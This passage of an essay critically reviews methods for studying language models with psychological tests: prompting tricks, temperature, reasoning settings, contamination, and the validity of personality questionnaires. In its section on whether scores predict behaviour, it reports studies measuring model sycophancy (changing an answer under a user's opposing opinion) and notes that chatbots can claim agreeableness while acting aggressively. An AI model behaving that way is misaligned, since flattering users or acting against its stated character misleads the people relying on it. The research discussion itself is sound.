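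The step-by-step result differs most from earlier research. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that the phrase raised accuracy by an average of about 36% across 17 models. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the largest change for any one model on one collection was the larger Llama 3 model's fall of 11 percentage points. That fall was statistically significant, but with 30 combinations of model and collection, one or two significant results would be likely by chance.

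The study is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. At an accuracy of about 80%, the difference between two sets of 750 answers has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The gains originally reported for question repetition were less than three points, so the lack of a significant gain for GPT-3.5 is only weak evidence against them.

The failures also have different causes. The 115% relative improvement advertised for emotional appeals came from picking the best of 11 phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all the phrases in the original data, the improvement was 2.58%. Psychology had a similar problem, with researchers often reporting their most favourable analysis.

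The step-by-step claim may have been true of the models that Kojima and colleagues tested. By 2024 many models wrote out their working without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters with the plain prompt and 931 with the added phrase, while its accuracy barely changed. The plain prompt was a poor control because it often produced the behaviour that the phrase was supposed to add. If older models did benefit, as Vaugrante and colleagues suspect, the original finding was sound but didn't carry over to new models, and better statistics would not have prevented the failure.

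All five techniques concern performance on reasoning problems, so the study is only indirect evidence about findings on, say, theory of mind. Its criticism of test materials and grading applies more widely. Vaugrante and colleagues found punctuation errors in 10.9% of the questions in one popular collection, CommonsenseQA. One of the tasks they print as an example is a garbled question about where people play the fiddle "in what state which comes first alphabetically". They also found that models used as graders made many mistakes, partly because the original task influenced their judgement. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 paper's greater acceptance of such grading.

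Newer models may be less sensitive to some changes in wording. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to reproduce published results. The model's conclusions matched the originals in 80% of cases with a neutral prompt, 82% when the researchers told it to expect a robust finding, and 77% when they told it to be sceptical. These differences are small, but the test covered only one model analysing data, and framing may have less effect on a task with a definite method than on a question about a moral dilemma.

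### Models that reason without being asked

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. In 2024, OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* warned that telling such models to think step by step may not help and can sometimes make them worse. Salah and Muneer's data support the claim that it may not help. With its reasoning switched on, Grok-4.1 solved 87 of 156 problems with a plain prompt and 85 with a step-by-step instruction. The reasoning setting made a far larger difference, with 55% of answers correct when it was on and 7% when it was off.

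More reasoning can make a model less accurate, particularly on tasks from psychology. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites research in which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on some cognitive psychology tasks was up to 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o answering directly. People also do worse at some tasks when they put their reasons into words.

Hagendorff's advice to add reasoning prompts is therefore out of date for these models, but researchers still need to control how much a model reasons, because it can change the result. They can now often do this with a setting. A later edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes "reasoning effort", with levels from "none" to "xhigh" on some models, and OpenAI still tells developers to specify it for the GPT-6 series. The pan-and-lid researcher could run her puzzles at the lowest and highest levels and see whether the intuitive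 error appears only at the lowest. If she doesn't choose a level, she may be comparing one company's default with another's.

### Temperature

At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

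Suppose a model gives the intuitive but wrong answer, $0.60, a probability of 55% and the correct answer, $0.30, a probability of 45%. In 100 runs, it would make the error about 55 times at temperature 1, about 60 times at 0.5, and every time at 0. A researcher working at 0 would report that the model always makes the mistake, although at temperature 1 it would answer correctly about 45% of the time. Testing 50 versions of the puzzle at 0 wouldn't reveal this if the probabilities were similar in each.

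Low temperature can also exaggerate differences between groups. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups. If a low temperature halves the spread and leaves the averages alone, the effect looks twice as large. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used models to simulate the participants in behavioural studies and found that low variance biased their estimates of the effects.

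Temperature seems to matter less for simple accuracy. Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant differences between temperatures of 0 and 1. Salah and Muneer argue that reasoning models are different, because switching reasoning on multiplied the number of correct answers by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. But the ratio rose because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3. The number with reasoning hardly changed, going from 42 to 43 out of 78.

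*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* notes that a temperature of 0 also does not guarantee identical answers. One cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, which can change the word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

The advice is also becoming impossible to follow. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause repetitive loops or worse reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1. This is a small loss for most psychological experiments. Repeating each prompt many times at the default setting gives a better picture of what users will encounter, and researchers can make the analysis reproducible by publishing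 every answer.

### Contamination and models that recognise a test

Contamination has become harder to avoid as models have learned more about psychology. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. They asked the models to recall the questions, to identify what each one measures, and to choose answers that would produce a particular score.

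Most models recalled the questions poorly. Their attempts had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, about the same as a plain description of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 did much better, at 0.56, and filled in a missing keyword 79% of the time. Nearly all the models could match the questions to the traits they measure, scoring an average of 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. GPT-5 could also hit a target score with an average error of 0.10 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

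Han and colleagues treat all three results as signs of contamination, but only the first directly tests memory for the questions. A person who had never seen a personality test could guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion. Rewording the question therefore won't hide its purpose, which makes the problem worse for researchers. If the prices in the pan-and-lid puzzle are changed, a model can't rely on a memorised answer and still has to work out what the lid costs. A questionnaire requires no such calculation, so a model that recognises the trait can choose whichever answer seems desirable.

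The experiment shows that models can do this when researchers name a target, but not whether they do it unasked. A researcher could test that by giving a model the same choice twice, once as a questionnaire item and once within an ordinary request for help, and comparing the answers.

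## Do tests made for people measure anything in a model?

In 2023 Hagendorff doubted that interviews with a model would be reliable, but thought that questionnaires, given on a large enough scale, could yield systematic information about its attitudes and behaviour. His table of subfields included a study of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). He took the study to show that models have "distinct personalities that can be accurately estimated".

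By August 2024 he and his co-authors had come to treat a self-report score as a fact about a model under a particular system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. A model instructed to act as a cheerful shop assistant may fill in a personality questionnaire differently from the same model instructed to act as a stern tutor, so a score for extraversion describes the model and its instructions together.

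Even with the instructions fixed, the score may not measure extraversion. Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent the scores are across repetitions, wordings or items, and validity is how well the test measures the construct it is said to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which gives consistent readings but doesn't measure temperature.

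### An audit by the standards of human testing

*Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) draws seven requirements from two sets of professional standards for testing people. A test should be reliable, valid for its intended use, and suited to what the model can read and write. The model should not have seen the material in training. Researchers who compare models need evidence that the test is valid for each one. A translated test needs its own evidence, and the procedure should be open enough for others to repeat.

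They then audited 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023, which had used 34 different tests. They gave a study full credit for reliability or validity if it offered any supporting evidence. Even by this lenient standard, no study had evidence for every requirement, and most had none for validity. Ten studies compared models, but only one had thoroughly checked that its test was valid for each of them.

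Reliability looked somewhat better, partly because some kinds of reliability are easy to achieve. At a temperature of 0, a model will give nearly the same answers every time, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a different wording. When one of the audited studies reversed the order of the answer scale, its models either changed their answers or kept choosing the same option regardless of the question.

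Nine of the 25 studies had altered the test material, as Hagendorff recommended to avoid contamination, but only one of them showed that the altered test gave the same results as the original. This is a problem for his rule, because a reworded item is a new item, and the evidence psychologists gathered on the old one may not apply to it. It hardly matters for the pan-and-lid puzzle, where anyone can check that the arithmetic is the same. But you can't tell just by reading "I rarely speak first in a group" and "I see myself as someone who is reserved" whether they measure the same trait to the same degree.

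Löhn and colleagues also complained that Hagendorff's rules mainly concern prompt design and neglect what makes a test meaningful. This is a fair description of the 2023 paper. Its only instruction on this, at the end of the rule about using many prompts, is that researchers should make sure the prompts are a reasonable way to measure the construct, with no explanation of how. The complaint applies less to the 2024 rewrite, in which Hagendorff and colleagues call for experiments that test hypotheses about constructs.

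### Separating a trait from a response bias

Suppose a model gives 4 out of 5 to the statement "I worry about things". The score may reflect something like anxiety or just a tendency to give high numbers. Psychologists separate the two by adding reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who favours high numbers agrees with both. A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question.

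In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used reversed items to find out why models get different personality scores. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, with each item in a new conversation, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Ten models were commercial, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

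Their analysis rests on a simple formula:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the bias. For a forward item like "I worry about things", k is +1, and for a reversed item it is −1. The trait therefore moves the answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias moves both the same way. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The trait is then m plus half the difference between the forward and reversed averages, and the bias is half their sum minus m. On a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, this gives:

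| Average on forward items | Average on reversed items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 (neutral) | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The first two respondents would both score 4 on a test with only forward items. On a test with only reversed items, the first would score 2, because researchers flip those answers before adding them up. So a researcher could make the first respondent look anxious or calm by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues found such shifts in real models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

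They compared models with people by correlating the forward and reversed averages. People with high averages on the forward neuroticism items tended to have low averages on the reversed ones, with a correlation (r) of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. The formula gives the share of variation that comes from bias as (1 + r)/2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items lowers the range for models only to about 78–87%.

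These figures describe differences between models, not the share of a model's answers that bias determines. If all the models were equally calm, bias would account for every remaining difference, however small, so the size of the bias matters too. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly as they got larger, but the commercial models had less of it. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about double on openness and extraversion. A single score from a leading model may therefore be no more biased than a person's on some traits. Comparing such models by their scores is still risky, because the forward and reversed averages tended to rise together even among the ten commercial models, though ten is too few for a firm conclusion.

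The study also undermines a common argument for reliability. Researchers often summarise how well a test's items agree with a figure called Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the average correlation between items, r̄, and their number, k:

alpha = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.61, alpha is 0.94, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. But models that differ only in how much they favour high numbers would produce the same agreement between items on a test with no reversed items.

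Meyer and colleagues checked this with 29 scales and tasks, adding 24 measures of risk preference to the five personality scales. The models' average correlation was 0.61 where all or nearly all the items ran in one direction, and about zero where the items were balanced. The higher the proportion of reversed items, the less consistent the models were (a correlation of −0.95). This relationship was much weaker in people (−0.41). The pattern held under ten combinations of prompting conditions. In some of these, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the open models, so temperature 0 can't be the whole explanation.

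The cause of the bias is unknown. A general tendency to agree doesn't explain it, because that would push every model towards high numbers, and some models favoured low ones. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain it either, since the personality results hardly changed when the researchers left out reversed items containing words like "not".

Even with balanced items, a model that recognises what a questionnaire measures, as most models can, may give the socially desirable answer to forward and reversed items alike. It would agree that it is kind and deny that it is cruel, and under the formula, these answers would count as a trait.

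### A refutation or a control?

Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks have the same problem as questionnaires. In their lottery task, the risky choice is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so a respondent who likes risk should switch between the letters, while one with a bias towards B will keep choosing B. On tasks balanced in this way, the models' consistency fell sharply, as it had on balanced questionnaires.

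If this were true of behavioural experiments in general, it would seriously weaken the 2024 paper, which had moved from questionnaires towards such experiments. The evidence is thin, however, because only three of the 29 measures are behavioural tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that did the same could look as if it just preferred one position.

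The study uses the method recommended in the 2024 paper. A trait predicts averages such as 4 on the original items and 2 on the reversed ones, while a bias predicts 4 on both, so the reversed items distinguish the two explanations. Hagendorff had already told researchers to shuffle the order of multiple-choice answers for a similar reason. The study is therefore best understood as a control that many personality studies lacked.

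Bias in a model's answers also matters less in experiments that compare two conditions within that model. If the bias adds one point to the answers in both conditions, subtracting one average from the other removes it. The filler-gap experiments use the same kind of subtraction. Meyer and colleagues studied stable differences between models, where there is no second condition to subtract. Their results are strong evidence against the personality research in Hagendorff's 2023 table, but they have little bearing on whether a model can follow a false-belief story.

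### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire with balanced items is still useless if its scores have no connection with what the respondent does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 models. They measured the models' self-reported Big Five traits and self-regulation, then gave them tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. The sycophancy task tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

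Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the scores were somewhat related to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would predict, and guessing would give 50%. A researcher who knew a model's score therefore could not have used human psychology to predict what the model would do. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. GPT-4o had 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, neither clearly better than chance.

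Each model's results in this part of the study came from 27 runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random seed. Training to follow instructions makes self-reports more stable, so many models' scores may have varied too little to reveal a link with anything.

A second experiment avoids that problem by making the scores vary widely. The researchers told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, written in three different ways. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three versions, but the effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent. A persona with strong self-regulation changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on how many risks the models took in a card game. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, so the gap between answers and behavior may be different in current models.

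### The case for personality scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the other side. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 under a new title. Löhn and colleagues singled it out for validating its test on every model.

The researchers tested 18 models with the same 300 items that Meyer and colleagues later used. They created 1,250 simulated respondents for each model by combining 50 short biographies (one describes someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter) with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers. They could then check whether a respondent who scored high for extraversion on the 300-item test also did so on a different, 44-item test.

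In GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, an older Google system, scores for the same trait on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.90. Correlations between different traits were much weaker, which a general preference for high numbers would not explain. The scores also correlated with those on other questionnaires roughly as people's do. For example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions failed these checks.

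The researchers then told four models to be, for example, "extremely" talkative or "a bit" lazy, and had them write social media posts. A separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the models' test scores, compared with about 0.38 for people.

The comparison with people favors the models. The same instruction shaped both the test answers and the posts, and the instructions ranged from extremely low to extremely high, which makes a strong correlation easier to get because few groups of people vary that much. The experiment does show that capable models can keep up a role in two kinds of writing.

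This explains how the same 300 items could succeed in one study and fail in the other. Serapio-García and colleagues gave them to one model playing 1,250 roles, while Meyer and colleagues gave them to 56 models with no role to play. The scores distinguished the roles but did not reliably distinguish the models. A developer writing a chatbot persona can use the first result. Someone who wants to know whether one company's model is more anxious than another's needs the kind of evidence that Meyer and colleagues failed to find.

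The results on behaviour can also be reconciled. A social media post is another way of presenting oneself in words, so a model told to be agreeable can write agreeable posts. The persona had little effect on whether a model kept or changed its answer under pressure, which is a choice rather than self-presentation. Serapio-García himself warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

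The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, limits its claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations". Hagendorff and colleagues reached a similar position in 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether a role that depends on a prompt should be called the model's personality. Löhn and colleagues doubt that a model is an individual in the psychologist's sense, since it learns from the writing of millions of people and can contradict itself from one prompt to the next.

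### Are psychological words justified?

Hagendorff defends psychological language with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description, that an eyelid closed, fits both boys. A thick description includes what the movement means, and so distinguishes the wink from the twitch.

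For a model, Hagendorff's thin description is an account of the network's internal activity, and his thick one uses psychological terms such as "reasoning" or "personality". His analogy with mental terms for people answers the objection that nothing inside a model corresponds to these words, but it doesn't show that any particular word fits. Ryle's example shows that a thick description can be false. Someone who thinks the first boy is winking is mistaken, and could find out by watching whether he does the same thing when nobody is there. For people, "neurotic" passes a comparable check, since those who say they worry also tend to deny that they keep their cool. The word mostly fails as a description of how models differ by default, because "gives high numbers" predicts their answers better.

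That simpler explanation doesn't mention the network's internal activity, so it isn't a thin description in Hagendorff's sense. He has researchers choose between describing the inside of the network and using rich psychological language, but they can also describe a pattern of behaviour in plain terms. The result does support him in one respect, because psychologists developed the idea of response bias to explain people's answers and it has turned out to explain models' answers too.

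His defence therefore holds for each word that passes its own test. In the reflection test, for example, describing GPT-3 as prone to intuitive errors correctly identified which wrong answer it would usually give. A personality score needs similar support. Meyer and colleagues point to research in which models judged more than 100,000 words. The researchers separated what the models had in common from each model's bias towards one end of the scale, then looked for any remaining pattern specific to that model. Such a pattern would be better evidence of a stable disposition, although it might not correspond to any human trait.

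Hagendorff also acknowledged other researchers' warning that psychological words often carry value judgements and can lead the public to expect things of a model that experts do not. He again replied that researchers need such words, but needing them does nothing to prevent the misunderstanding.

His own table shows the danger, because it includes a finding that GPT-3 and another model scored above people on Machiavellianism or psychopathy. None of the nine Machiavellianism items on that study's questionnaire is reverse-scored, so a model that answered 4 to everything would score 4 out of 5 for Machiavellianism. It would also give a 4 to a statement that it never manipulates anyone.
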